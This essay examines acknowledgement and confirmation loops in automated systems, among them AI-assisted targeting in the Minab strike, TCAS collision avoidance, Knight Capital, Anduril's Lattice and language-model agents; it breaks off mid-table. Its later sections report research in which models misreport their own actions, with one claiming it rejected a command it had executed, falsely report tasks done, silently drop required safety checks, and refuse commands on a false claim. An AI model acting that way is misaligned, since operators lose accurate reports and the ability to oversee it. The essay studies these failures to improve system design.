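On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, an American strike hit an elementary school in Minab. It killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. No published official finding establishes what part AI played, though critics often cite the strike as an example of AI targeting gone wrong. In mid-October the Pentagon said its investigation was still under way.

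Officials who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg about the internal investigation gave the most detailed account. They said the school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound, and that the main targeting database still listed it as a military site. Satellite images had shown changes there for almost a decade. An analyst reportedly noticed some of them in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to that database, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (2026).

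The same officials said some staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated intelligence. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software was to blame. If both statements are accurate, those staff expected a check that Palantir did not consider its job. The New Indian Express notes that the available reporting does not show that an AI system decided on its own to attack the school. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, has said people kept the final authority over what to attack and when.

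On this account, a person who compared the proposed target with the database would have found that they matched. More time would have helped only if the person had used it to check other sources, such as recent satellite images. The Pentagon has specialists for this work, who map where civilians live and suggest less dangerous ways to attack. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that none of them reviewed the Minab site. It also cites Bloomberg's report that Maven had cut much of the work on target lists from hours to minutes.

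US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and the order for such a large assault left staff less time to finalise them, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. Reviewing 1,000 targets for 30 minutes each would take 500 hours, or about a week for ten analysts working eight-hour days. Analysts could do many of these reviews before a war begins, since buildings don't move, but someone would have to check again if the attack came months later. For fixed targets like the school, careful checking depends more on having enough analysts than on how fast the software runs.

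Software might do some of this checking. After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies that people may have missed. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that it had already found some anomalies, but gave no figure for false alarms. If it wrongly flagged 9% of targets, the false-alarm rate of MITRE's readback checker, a list of 1,000 would produce about 90 unnecessary warnings. Investigating them at half an hour each would take 45 hours, far less than reviewing the whole list. The time saved would be worthwhile only if the function also caught most of the real errors, including those repeated in its own database.

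## Aircraft collision avoidance and Knight Capital: two automated loops without a human

Software that checks other software, like the function Palantir added to Maven, is useful only if something happens when it finds a fault. Two civilian systems show why. Airliners carry computers that exchange messages to settle which aircraft should climb and which should descend. In 2012, the American broker Knight Capital received accurate reports of its completed trades, but its order-routing program kept trading for 45 minutes. No person takes part in either exchange, although pilots still have to fly the manoeuvre their computer recommends.

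### How two aircraft choose opposite directions

Airliners use TCAS II (Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System), which works independently of air traffic control. It queries the transponders of nearby aircraft and divides the distance to each aircraft by the closing speed to estimate the time left. If a collision looks possible, it issues a resolution advisory, which is an instruction to the pilots to climb, descend or limit their vertical speed. An FAA booklet on TCAS II traces work on collision avoidance back to a collision between two airliners over the Grand Canyon in 1956. Early designs failed partly because the two aircraft need compatible manoeuvres, which requires a reliable link between them.

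Suppose aircraft A and B are approaching each other at the same altitude. The exchange follows rules in ICAO's *Annex 10*, a set of standards from the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency:

1. A's computer identifies B as a threat and decides that A should climb.
2. A sends B a coordination message that says "do not pass above". The instruction itself takes two bits, and four more bits let B's computer detect errors and reject a damaged message.
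3. B's transponder replies, but only if it can deliver the message to B's collision-avoidance computer.
4. If A receives no reply, it repeats the message, making between 6 and 12 attempts in a tenth of a second. Then it carries on without one.
5. When B's computer identifies A as a threat, it obeys the restriction, tells B's pilots to descend and sends A the message "do not pass below".

Each aircraft repeats its message once per second for as long as its advisory lasts, then sends a cancellation.

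B's reply in step 3 shows that the message can reach the computer that will use it, unlike the machine receipt from the drone's radio in the river search. But the reply doesn't show what B will do. That information comes in B's own coordination message in step 5, which A's computer can compare with its own choice.

Sometimes both computers identify a threat before either has received a message from the other, and both choose to climb. Every transponder has a fixed 24-bit address, and the aircraft with the higher address must reverse. Both computers have both addresses, so they don't need to negotiate. A narrow exception applies when the direction chosen by one aircraft would make the two cross altitudes. The aircraft with the lower address may then choose independently for the first few seconds, and the other has to conform.

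The rule works only if the message reaches the aircraft that has to give way. If B has the higher address and none of A's messages arrive, both aircraft keep climbing, even if A receives everything that B sends. Repetition makes this unlikely. If each message has an independent 50% chance of arriving, six in a row fail 1.6% of the time, and all twelve sent over two seconds fail about once in 4,000 encounters. Repetition can't provide the certainty that the Two Generals problem rules out, but neither aircraft needs to know that the other knows its choice. Repetition doesn't help if a transponder is broken, however, and TCAS gives no protection against an aircraft without a working one.

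### What the exchange costs in altitude

The coordination takes very little of the available time. The figures below come from ICAO and the FAA.

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Nominal warning before closest approach | 15 to 35 seconds, depending mainly on altitude |
| Interval between coordination messages | 1 second |
| All attempts to get a reply to one message | 0.1 seconds |
| Longest delay from a transponder's reply to the advisory on the pilots' display | 1.5 seconds |
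| Pilots' expected response to a first advisory | 5 seconds |
| Pilots' expected response to a reversed advisory | 2.5 seconds |
| Life of a restriction that the other aircraft has stopped repeating | 6 seconds |

A climb or descent advisory normally calls for 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. If the advisory comes 25 seconds before closest approach and the pilots respond as expected, each aircraft moves about 460 feet. This adds about 920 feet of separation if the aircraft move in opposite directions, but none if both climb at the same rate.

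An aircraft loses 25 feet of movement for each second of delay, so it would lose only about 2.5 feet even if its computer held back the advisory for all the attempts. If the pilots had to agree by radio, with 4 seconds for a proposal and 4 for a readback, each aircraft would lose 200 feet, more than two fifths of its movement. Automating the exchange is clearly better for a decision with so little time and only two possible answers.

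ICAO's standards also show how much depends on what happens after the exchange. They set limits on the number of collisions in simulated encounters, as a share of the number expected without the system. An order from the Civil Aviation Authority of Bangladesh, CAAB (2024), repeats them:

| The other aircraft | Collisions allowed, per 100 without the system |
|---|---|
| Has no collision-avoidance system | 18 |
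| Has one, but does not follow its advisory | 32 |
| Has one and follows its advisory | 4 |

The middle row is surprising because it allows a higher risk when an aircraft sends a coordination message and then ignores its own advisory than when it sends nothing. This is probably because the message still limits which way the other aircraft can go, so the other computer plans around a manoeuvre that never happens. These figures are the worst results a design may produce in simulation, not accident rates, but they suggest that sending a false acceptance can do more harm than sending no reply.

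### Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were converging at the same altitude near Überlingen, in southern Germany. The air traffic controller noticed late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seconds later, TCAS instructed the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. The Boeing's crew obeyed TCAS and the Tupolev's crew obeyed the controller, so both aircraft descended until they collided. All 71 people on board died.

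The two computers had correctly chosen opposite directions, but their messages covered only what each had advised. Neither crew had sent anything like a WILCO. The controller did not know what TCAS had told them, and his order was sensible given the information he had.

Under current FAA guidance, pilots should follow an advisory when it contradicts a controller. Once a crew reports that they are responding to an advisory, the controller must not give them a contrary instruction. This rule still depends on the crew's report, which may take several seconds to come if they are in the middle of an emergency manoeuvre.

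Engineers also changed the software so that version 7.1 of TCAS II can reverse its advisories in more situations where both aircraft are climbing or both are descending. According to the FAA, this was a response to Überlingen and a 2001 near miss in Japan, in both of which pilots had manoeuvred against their advisories. ICAO's standard also requires the computer to monitor its own aircraft's vertical speed. If the crew aren't complying, its calculations must use the actual speed instead of assuming compliance. At Überlingen, an early enough reversal would have told the Boeing's crew to climb while the Tupolev went on descending.

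Measuring vertical speed seems a better check than asking the crew to press a WILCO button. It takes none of the pilots' time, and it would expose a crew who accepted the advisory and then obeyed the controller. But it isn't instant, because pilots have 5 seconds to respond, and the crew of an aircraft that is still level after 2 seconds may be about to comply. ICAO's deadline for all units to meet the new requirement was 1 January 2017, more than 14 years after the collision.

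### Knight Capital's 212 orders

Knight was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its order router, SMARS, split customers' orders, known as parent orders, into smaller child orders and sent those to exchanges. The account below comes from the findings in the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). Knight accepted the order as part of a settlement, without admitting or denying the findings.

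SMARS contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. While it was in use, other code counted the shares bought or sold for each parent order and stopped Power Peg when the order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved this counting code to an earlier point in the program without testing whether Power Peg still worked.

In July 2012 Knight set out to install new software on its eight SMARS servers, but a technician missed one and nobody checked his work. The software reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting attached to an order, that had once switched on Power Peg. On 1 August, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg, which kept sending child orders because the count no longer stopped it.

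The eighth server received 212 parent orders. In about 45 minutes, SMARS turned them into 4 million trades, or nearly 19,000 for each customer order. The trades covered 397 million shares in 154 companies. They left Knight with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want, and it had also sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. Getting out of these positions cost Knight more than $460 million, or roughly $10 million for each minute the fault lasted.

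Knight's technicians then made the fault worse. They tried to fix it while the system was still trading. At one point they removed the new software from the seven servers that were working, and those servers began to run Power Peg as well. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. It later paid $12 million to settle the SEC's charges, the first brought under the agency's market access rule (SEC, 2013).

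### Reports that changed nothing

The exchanges did nothing wrong. They received valid orders, carried them out and reported the trades. Knight received the reports, and one part of its order system detected that the parent orders had been filled but did not pass this information to SMARS.

Suppose a customer wants 1,000 shares and SMARS buys them in lots of 100, close to the average size of that morning's trades. If SMARS keeps a correct count, it stops after ten completion reports. Without the count, it sends an eleventh order and keeps going, even though every report is accurate.

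Making SMARS wait for each report would not have solved this. Each parent order led to about seven trades per second, or one every 0.14 seconds. If the exchange's report came back within 0.05 seconds, a router that waited for it could have kept up the same pace. For this kind of error, using the reports matters far more than waiting for them. A router that counted them without waiting would have stopped almost as soon as each order was full, with perhaps one extra trade already on its way.

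Power Peg is also unusually good evidence because Knight ran the same function with and without a working count. The exchanges reported completed trades in both periods. According to the commission, the count was the reason Power Peg stopped in one period and not in the other.

Knight had other warnings. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 automated emails that named SMARS and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". The emails concerned separate orders, for trading before the market opened, but resulted from the same installation mistake. This gave Knight almost an hour and a half to find the fault before the market opened at 9:30. Nobody acted on the emails, because Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read them.

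Knight had a second chance after the market opened. Trades that its systems could not match to an unfilled order went into a holding account with a limit of $2 million. Senior staff saw the account growing, but the limit was not connected to anything that could stop trading. Knight's unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million per second on average, so an automatic stop at the limit might have ended the episode within seconds. The monitoring screen did not show the limit or any alarm, and it lagged when trading was heavy.

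Knight had already built such a stop into another system. In October 2011 one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to quote prices, which cost the firm nearly $7.5 million. Among other changes, Knight then made the desk's system stop quoting after it received a completed trade. It made no similar change to SMARS, and the commission criticised it for fixing only the exact problem that had just occurred.

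### Three conditions for a useful automated reply

These cases suggest that an automated reply is worth sending if it meets three conditions:

- It carries content that the sender can check against something it already knows, such as the direction it has chosen or the number of shares it was asked to buy.
- The result of that check changes what a machine does next.
- If the reply does not arrive, the sender has a defined action to take.

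| Message | Content to check | Effect on the next action | If it is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCAS reply to a coordination message | Very little | The sender stops repeating | Up to 12 attempts, then carry on |
| TCAS message with the other aircraft's choice | A direction | The receiver chooses the opposite direction, or reverses if it has the higher address | Choose from the positions and speeds of the two aircraft |
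| Trade reports at Knight | Shares bought or sold | None on Power Peg | Power Peg kept sending orders |
| Knight's warning emails | The name of the faulty function | None | Looks the same as a healthy system |

The trade reports met the first condition very well, which shows that accurate content isn't enough. The TCAS reply barely meets it but is still useful because it keeps the channel clear by ending the repetition.

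When a reply is missing, the right action depends on whether acting or waiting is more dangerous. An aircraft on a collision course has to manoeuvre even if the other aircraft doesn't reply, so TCAS proceeds without the reply. A broker loses little by pausing a customer's order for a minute, so a router should stop if it can't determine how many shares it has bought.

Meeting all three conditions doesn't make a loop safe. TCAS relies on the altitude that the other aircraft reports, so two computers can choose opposite directions based on a wrong altitude. The sender and checker then share the same error. Überlingen also shows that a correct exchange can fail if a person has to carry out the result and has conflicting orders from another source.

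Engineers can easily test these conditions by giving a sender false replies, or none, and watching whether its behaviour changes. The commission said that retesting Power Peg in 2005 could have shown that the count no longer worked. Such a test needs one order for a few shares and a simulated exchange that keeps reporting trades after the order is full.

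## Anduril's Lattice software: acknowledgement states for tasking drones

Lattice is the American company Anduril's software platform for giving tasks to drones, sensors and other equipment. Lawrence (2026), in *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years*, reports that the US Army is extending a command system built on Lattice to more units. Anduril publishes its instructions for connecting outside developers' equipment, so anyone can read which replies Lattice expects from software.

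Anduril calls the receiver of a task an agent. Its *Tasks overview* defines an agent as a service, asset, group or human that can accept and perform tasks, so the word doesn't imply AI. Anduril's *Integrate with Lattice Tasking* lists task types ranging from AreaSearch, which would suit the river search, to Strike.

### From SENT to DONE

Every task in Lattice has a state, which the agent updates by sending a message. Anduril's *Integrate an agent*, the current guide, gives the states in this order:

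| State | Meaning | What kind of reply it is |
|---|---|---|
| SENT | Lattice has sent the task | None, because the agent hasn't answered |
| MACHINE_RECEIPT | The agent has received the task | Receipt |
| ACK | The agent acknowledges the task | Receipt |
| WILCO | The agent intends to carry out the task | Acceptance |
| EXECUTING | The agent has started work | Progress report |
| DONE_OK | The agent reports success | Completion report |
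| DONE_NOT_OK | The task has ended without success | Refusal, failure or cancellation |

The names MACHINE_RECEIPT and WILCO match those on military data links, but in Lattice a program can send every reply. None of the states includes a readback, in which the recipient repeats the order. If the operator marks the north bank when he means the south, the task can reach DONE_OK with the mistake undetected.

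Developers can also leave states out. Anduril's older *Lifecycle* page calls the state model "intentionally flexible". If no WILCO arrives, the operator can't tell whether the agent is still deciding or never sends that state, unless he knows how the developer programmed the agent.

### Version numbers

Lattice keeps two version numbers for each task. According to Anduril's online documentation as of December 2024, the definition version rises when the task itself changes, and the status version rises when its state changes. Both start at 1. In the full sequence, SENT has status version 1, MACHINE_RECEIPT has 2 and EXECUTING has 5.

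The status version prevents a late message from replacing a newer status on the display. Lattice ignores any update with a lower version number than the latest it has received, according to docs.rs' *lattice-sdk 0.1.2*, a reference for programmers. If an agent sends WILCO as version 4 and EXECUTING as version 5, but version 5 arrives first, the screen stays at EXECUTING instead of going back to WILCO.

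If the operator moves the search area while the drone is on its way, a reply that includes definition version 1 would show that the drone is still working from the old order. But the sample update in the current guide's REST code (REST is one of two ways for programs to exchange messages with Lattice) omits the definition version and gives only the task's ID, its status version, the new state and the sender.

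An agent can't use either number to discover that it has missed a task. Lattice's version numbers restart with each task, and its task IDs are random unless the sender chooses them, so a missed task doesn't leave a visible gap as a missed message does in a numbered fleet broadcast.

### Refusing a task and refusing to stop

An agent that can't do a task reports DONE_NOT_OK with the error code REJECTED. The same state with the code FAILED means something went wrong during the task, and with CANCELLED it means the agent stopped on request. An operator whose screen showed only the state could not tell whether the agent had refused, failed or been cancelled. DONE_NOT_OK is also final, so if a drone refuses a search because its battery is low, the operator has to create a new task for it to do the search later.

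Anduril's *Command agents and operate on tasks* explains that Lattice immediately cancels a task it has not yet sent to an agent. If it has already sent the task, Lattice passes the cancellation request to the agent, which can accept or refuse. An agent that refuses keeps its current state and attaches the error code REJECTED, so the operator sees EXECUTING and REJECTED together. EXECUTING with no error may mean that the agent has not answered yet.

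It makes sense to let an agent refuse a cancellation, because changing a record in Lattice does not stop a drone, and a released payload can't be recalled. The agent may be the only part of the system with data on how far the task has gone. If Lattice marked a task as cancelled without the agent's confirmation, the operator might believe the task had stopped when it was still under way.

An agent might refuse to cancel a task that it could have stopped. In Anduril's sample code, the agent refuses every cancellation while a setting marks the task as active. A real developer would need a narrower rule, since an active task is usually the one an operator most wants to stop. Operators would also need to know, before they send a task, when they will no longer be able to cancel it.

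### The sample agent's shortcut

*Integrate an agent* includes a short program that shows developers how to receive tasks. When a task arrives, the program reads its ID and version number, prints the target and reports EXECUTING. It skips MACHINE_RECEIPT, ACK and WILCO, so EXECUTING has status version 2 instead of 5.

The program would report EXECUTING even if the task had no target, because the code that reads the target prints "no target set" and then continues. Anduril tells developers that a real agent should first check whether it can perform the task, and reject it if it can't.

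This is sample code and does not show how fielded systems behave. An earlier sample in Anduril's *Update tasks* takes the same shortcut but, as printed, would never report EXECUTING, because it omits the `await` that Python needs to run that step. Another page shows a task going from SENT to MACHINE_RECEIPT to EXECUTING, so the documentation uses several routes. The samples do show that an agent can skip acceptance, and a developer in a hurry might well copy them.

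### Missed tasks and heartbeats

Anduril warns that task delivery "does not wait for the agent to acknowledge receipt", so an agent can silently miss a task if its connection drops. Suppose the drone flies behind a hill and loses its connection, but neither end detects the break. Lattice sends the river search and marks it SENT. The drone never receives the task, and its software has no indication that one was sent. Cancellations use the same connection, so a drone already on a task could miss an order to stop.

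The remedy is a heartbeat that Lattice sends to the agent. If one fails to arrive, the agent can assume that the connection has failed and reconnect. The settings depend on which of two interfaces the developer uses:

| Interface | Heartbeat if the developer sets nothing | Shortest interval |
|---|---|---|
| StreamAsAgent (REST) | Every 30 seconds | 1 second |
| ListenAsAgent (gRPC) | None | Not stated separately |

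With the default 30-second heartbeat interval, a link that fails just after a heartbeat may go unnoticed for about 30 seconds. A drone flying at 30 metres per second covers 900 metres in that time. If failures are equally likely at any moment, the average delay is 15 seconds. A developer who tolerates one missed heartbeat before reconnecting adds another 30 seconds.

A 1-second interval cuts the longest delay to about a second, but for 200 agents it raises traffic from about 7 heartbeats a second to 200. It also causes more false alarms. If 1% of heartbeats arrive too late and each late one triggers a reconnection, each agent will reconnect about once an hour at the default interval and 36 times an hour at the 1-second interval.

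A missing machine receipt can often reveal a lost task long before the drone misses a heartbeat. This works only if the agent normally sends its first reply promptly and a program on the operator's side raises an alert when a task stays in SENT too long. The heartbeat is still useful when Lattice has no tasks to send, because it lets the agent repair the connection before the next task.

Heartbeats also need a timer at the receiving end to detect when one is missing. The sample agent requests heartbeats and logs each one, but its code has no such timer. Until a developer adds one, missing heartbeats will go unnoticed, as Knight Capital's warning emails did.

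The operator's map may not show the fault either. In Anduril's example, a separate program publishes the drone's position every 5 seconds and always lists the drone as online and healthy. That program could keep running after the connection that delivers tasks had failed, so the drone would look normal on the map while receiving no orders.

### Four updates or one

The full sequence has four updates up to the start of work: MACHINE_RECEIPT, ACK, WILCO and EXECUTING. If the agent waits for Lattice to answer each update before sending the next, the four take 2.4 seconds over a link with a 0.6-second round trip, slightly slower than the satellite link in the river example. Sending only EXECUTING would take 0.6 seconds.

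The extra 1.8 seconds hardly matter for a drone flight of ten minutes, but they matter much more in missile defence. In the Patriot example, the crew had 12 seconds to decide. Four updates would take up a fifth of that time, while one would take up a twentieth.

An agent that sent all four updates without waiting would get them to Lattice in about 0.3 seconds plus transmission time. If the updates arrived out of order, Lattice would ignore the stale ones and display the latest state. The delay therefore depends mainly on how the developer writes the agent.

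If 200 agents each receive a task, the full sequence produces 800 updates before work begins, whether or not the agents wait. If each agent sends only EXECUTING, there are 200 updates. Lattice also replies to every update, which doubles the number of messages in both cases.

### What the states can tell an operator

If one program sends all four updates within a fraction of a second, the first three add almost no information, because the fourth, EXECUTING, already shows that the task arrived and that the program responded to it.

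Separate replies are useful when they come from different programs or at different times. If the radio software sends MACHINE_RECEIPT and the mission software sends ACK, a receipt without an ACK suggests that the mission software has crashed. A drone that is busy for the next 20 minutes can send WILCO now, so the operator knows he doesn't need to find another drone, and EXECUTING when it starts the task.

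The value of WILCO depends on what the software checks before sending it. Suppose 10 of every 100 tasks are impossible for a drone. An agent that accepts everything sends 100 WILCOs, and 10% of them are wrong. An agent that detects 8 of the impossible tasks sends 8 refusals and 92 WILCOs, of which about 2% are wrong. The operator sees the same word from both agents, so he needs a record of how often each one has completed the tasks it accepted.

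EXECUTING and DONE_OK are also only the agent's own reports. *Tasks overview* describes the state as the stage of the task "as reported by the agent". An operator or a program can check EXECUTING against the drone's reported position, but completion is harder to check. The sample agent, for example, sends DONE_OK when the operator asks it to finish, without checking what it has achieved. Language-model agents sometimes report that they have completed a task when they haven't.

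In Lattice, an agent can also include its progress, an estimate of how the task will go, and a result. These fields could give the operator more information than the state does. If the drone estimates that it will finish the river search at 14:35, the operator can see that it will miss the 14:20 deadline, which WILCO alone would not show.

Each update also includes an author, which can be a person's account or a system. If the developer fills in this field correctly, it would help an investigator find out whether a person or a program accepted a task, but not whether the person had read the order.

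None of the states records human confirmation. An operator usually creates a task by pressing a button labelled "Execute Task", but a program can create one too. A force that wants human confirmation has to require it before the task is created, or build a separate confirmation step into the agent.

### How the documentation changed from 2024 to 2026

The seven states stayed the same, but the advice about lost connections and cancellation changed considerably. Some of the older documentation was online by December 2024 and was still in use during 2025.

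| Subject | Older documentation, 2024–2025 | Documentation in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First reply | ACK or MACHINE_RECEIPT | MACHINE_RECEIPT, then ACK |
| Status version of the first reply | 1 in the example | 2 |
| Cancellation | The agent stops immediately | The agent may refuse |
| Agent not listening | The task fails to send | The agent may miss a task if its connection drops silently |
| Finding a broken connection | Reconnect when the connection closes | Reconnect when it closes or a heartbeat is missing |

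The two statements about an agent that isn't listening can both be true. Lattice can report a failure if it detects that no agent is connected. The newer warning covers a connection that has failed but that Lattice still treats as open.

Anduril introduced StreamAsAgent, with its heartbeats, in February 2026, according to *Server-sent events (SSE) for tasking* (2026). Under an earlier method that docs.rs describes, the agent asked for a task and Lattice could hold the request open for up to five minutes, so an agent could have waited that long before detecting a possible fault. The warning about missed tasks seems newer than the heartbeats, since the March 2026 version of *Update tasks* did not include it.

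Anduril's *Cancel tasks API* says the new cancellation feature gives developers "greater control" over tasks, but the benefit to operators is less clear. Under the older rule, the agent was supposed to stop, though software could not always guarantee that it would. The newer rule is more realistic, and the operator is at least told explicitly if the agent refuses.

### Evidence from exercises

Public reports show that the US military uses Lattice in large exercises, but they contain very little information about its acknowledgements. *What's unique about Northcom's Falcon Peak 26.2 counter-drone exercise* (Vincent, 2026) describes a September 2026 test in which at least 20 companies fed sensor and targeting data into Lattice. Vincent gives no figures for lost tasks, refusals or agents' reply times.

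An exercise under jamming would be a better test of the connection problem. The U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* says soldiers at the Ivy Mass exercise in May 2026 fought through cyber and electromagnetic attacks while using the command system that includes Lattice. The Army says the exercise stressed every part of the system but does not say how many orders failed to arrive.

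The most relevant public failure happened in May 2025, when the US Navy was trying to launch 30 drone boats that relied on Lattice. The boats rejected their inputs and automatically idled, according to Law in Action's critical blog post *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* They became a potential hazard to other vessels, and crews spent the night towing them to shore. The Navy said the exercise was handled safely. An Anduril spokesperson called test failures that Reuters documented "isolated examples" across hundreds of tests, according to a copy of the report on LexisNexis.

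It isn't clear whether the boats refused tasks, as the REJECTED code describes, or had some other fault. The episode does show that stopping isn't always a safe response to an order that software can't accept, because a boat without power, unlike a drone waiting on the ground, can drift into the path of other boats.

Lattice could supply much better evidence because it records changes of state as agents report them. After an exercise, analysts could count how many tasks stayed in SENT, how long agents took to reply and how many accepted tasks ended in failure. To find out how often DONE_OK was wrong, they would also need an independent record of what each drone did.

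## Language-model agents that acknowledge orders

Researchers have some of the independent records for language-model agents that public reports on Lattice lack. They run the agents in simulated shops, phone companies and workshops, then compare each agent's report with what changed in the simulation. The results suggest that a fluent "understood" or "done" is weak evidence on its own that the agent understood or did the task, and the reply can take several seconds to produce.

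### A receipt, a restatement and a report

Suppose a language-model agent now directs the drone that searches the north bank. Its radio can still return a machine receipt, because fixed code sends that without calling the model. The receipt takes almost no time and always means the same thing, though a bug can make even fixed code unreliable. In an early version of the memory tool described in *Memory in the Loop* (Khan and Lipizzi, 2026), two notes saved at once could get the same ID. One then silently overwrote the other, which destroyed 47% of the saves.

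The agent can also restate the order: "Understood, I will search the north bank between the bridges by 14:20." This looks like a readback, but the model may generate the sentence separately from the command it sends to the autopilot, and the two can differ. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (Bajrami, Elshamouty and Kraus, 2026) describes such a mismatch in a test of models that direct a robot. With a person 0.6 metres away, the rules capped the robot's speed at 30%, but the operator asked for 50%. The model issued the movement command at 50%, then replied that it had rejected the request.

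The readback should therefore come from fixed code that reads the autopilot command. This fits the advice in *AI and the Limits of Natural Language for Command* (Freestone, 2026), a paper for the Australian Army. Freestone argues that natural language evolved for communication between people and is badly suited to commanding machines. Armed forces standardise their spoken orders to reduce misunderstanding, and he thinks some of the same measures would make agents safer. He still recommends against using agents for tasks that require high trust or autonomous decisions.

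A generated restatement can also help by keeping the order in the part of the conversation that the model can still see. Khan and Lipizzi stated five facts early in a conversation and showed the models only the last four messages. When later asked for the facts, the models recalled none, even if warned that their history was short. Models that restated every fact in every reply recalled all five in all 20 runs. Restating the facts raised the bill for 25 exchanges by 23% to 58%, depending on the model.

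The completion report is the hardest of the three to trust, because the model can generate "search complete" whether or not the drone has searched anything.

### Task states in Agent2Agent

Agent2Agent (A2A) is a protocol through which one agent gives work to another, even if different companies built them. Google published it in April 2025, and version 1.0 became final on 12 March 2026, according to Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*. The agent that sends a task can't see the other agent's model, memory or plan. It sees the task's messages, its results and one of nine states:

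| State | Meaning | Kind of reply |
|---|---|---|
| SUBMITTED | The task has arrived | Receipt |
| WORKING | The agent is processing the task | Progress report |
| INPUT_REQUIRED | The agent needs more information | Question |
| AUTH_REQUIRED | The agent needs authentication | Request for credentials |
| COMPLETED | The task has finished successfully | Completion report |
| FAILED | The task has ended with an error | Failure report |
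| CANCELED | The task stopped before it was complete | Cancellation report |
| REJECTED | The agent has declined the task | Refusal |
| UNSPECIFIED | The state is unknown | None |

Google Cloud's *REST Resource* defines the A2A state SUBMITTED as "successfully submitted and acknowledged". The definition doesn't specify whether the model has read the task, so the sender should treat SUBMITTED only as confirmation of receipt. Unlike Lattice, A2A has separate states for refusal, failure and cancellation, but it has no equivalent of WILCO and no readback.

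By default, the call that sends a task blocks until the task ends or the agent needs something, so the sender waits for the completion report. Ghumare considers this sensible for a five-second answer but not for a twenty-minute job. If the river search takes ten minutes, a planning agent using the default will wait ten minutes before its program moves on. The developer can instead have the call return immediately, then check the task's state at intervals or have the other agent send updates.

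A COMPLETED state may show only that the agent returned some text. In Ghumare's sample agent, cut down from one that the project supplies, the program reports WORKING, calls the agent, sends back whatever text the agent returns and then sets the task to COMPLETED with the message "Done!". If the text were "I could not find the river", the task would still end as COMPLETED. A developer building a real system should add a check, but the protocol can't detect whether the check exists.

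### Four to six seconds per command

Bajrami and colleagues measured how long four models took to respond to scripted commands for a humanoid robot working near people. Each session began with the same written safety rules, followed by 100 commands. Each model ran five sessions with its full conversation history and five with a shortened one, for a total of 40. The main tests used text commands and made-up sensor readings, so no real robot moved.

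These are the results with the full history. Three models ran on their developers' servers and one on a single graphics card in the laboratory.

| Model | Median time per command | Time exceeded by the slowest 5% | Rule violations in 500 commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (hosted) | 4.4 seconds | 13.0 seconds | 19 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (hosted) | 4.9 seconds | 9.9 seconds | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (hosted) | 5.9 seconds | 8.5 seconds | 0 |
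| qwen3:8b (local) | 1.26 seconds | 1.66 seconds | 156 |

The local model answered fastest and broke the rules most often. It was much smaller than the leading models of 2026, so its results are a poor guide to what local models in general can do.

These times are long compared with the other parts of a readback loop. In the satellite example, the loop took about 5.1 seconds when a person checked the readback and 1.1 seconds when a program did. If the drone needs 4.4 to 5.9 seconds to compose its readback, the automated loop takes 5.4 to 6.9 seconds, longer than the 5.1 seconds with a person checking. With the local model, it takes 2.3 seconds. These totals probably overstate the delay for a readback alone, because the measured times include querying sensors and issuing movement commands. Khan and Lipizzi give about 1 second as typical for a single reasoning step by a model.

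The slowest replies matter more when there is a deadline. The Patriot example left 12 seconds for a decision, and GPT-4o-mini took longer than that on at least one command out of twenty. Long conversations can make the delay much longer. In an earlier run without caching, which lets a provider reuse its processing of earlier text, Claude's median delay rose from 17.6 seconds early in the session to 85 seconds near the end.

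A common design keeps the model out of any control loop that needs a quick response. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026) surveys systems in which the model sets goals every few seconds or minutes while a conventional controller keeps the machine stable. It treats a slow model as a network delay and a failed call as a lost message, after which the controller keeps its last setting. Keeping the last setting works well for the river search, because the drone can continue flying its pattern while it waits for the model, but it is dangerous if the missing reply would have told the drone to stop.

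### Instructions that models stopped following

The safety rules in the robot test required each model to check the camera, the distance to the nearest person and the battery before every movement. Late in the sessions, once the battery had fallen below 15%, Claude and Gemini checked only the battery, Claude for up to 15 commands in a row and Gemini for up to 12. This caused no violation, since refusing to move was correct while the battery was low. But an operator who read only the refusals couldn't have known that the models had stopped checking for people.

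GPT-4o-mini made a different mistake. After the camera came back on, it still refused up to eight commands in a row, fluently claiming that the camera was "disconnected".

Bajrami and colleagues tried to prevent stale acknowledgements by showing the models only the last 20 messages and a summary of the rest. Lapses such as skipped checks and needless refusals fell by 42% to 57% for the hosted models, and GPT-4o-mini stopped refusing over the reconnected camera. But GPT-4o-mini also acted less safely. Its rule violations rose from 3.8 to 7.2 per session, apparently because the shorter history left out the early exchanges where it had formed the habit of checking every sensor.

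One Gemini session failed when the model issued the stop command hundreds of times without finishing its reply, so the operator would have heard nothing. The team then capped commands at 20 per reply.

All three hosted models were small and cheap, and stronger ones may follow instructions for longer. The models ranked in the same order in a preliminary rerun with a simulated robot.

### When a slow check gets dropped

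People under time pressure skip checks that take too long, and software can do the same if its designers set a time limit. Khan and Lipizzi measured this effect in an agent that sorted 24 security alerts, half of them reworded duplicates of earlier ones, over four turns. The agent could see only its last four exchanges, so it tended to forget what it had already investigated. Before each investigation, fixed code searched a record of past actions and blocked any repeat. The searches were limited to a total of 100 milliseconds per turn, and once that time ran out, the agent acted unchecked.

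| Added delay per check | Checks that fitted | Duplicate investigations, out of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19 | 0 |
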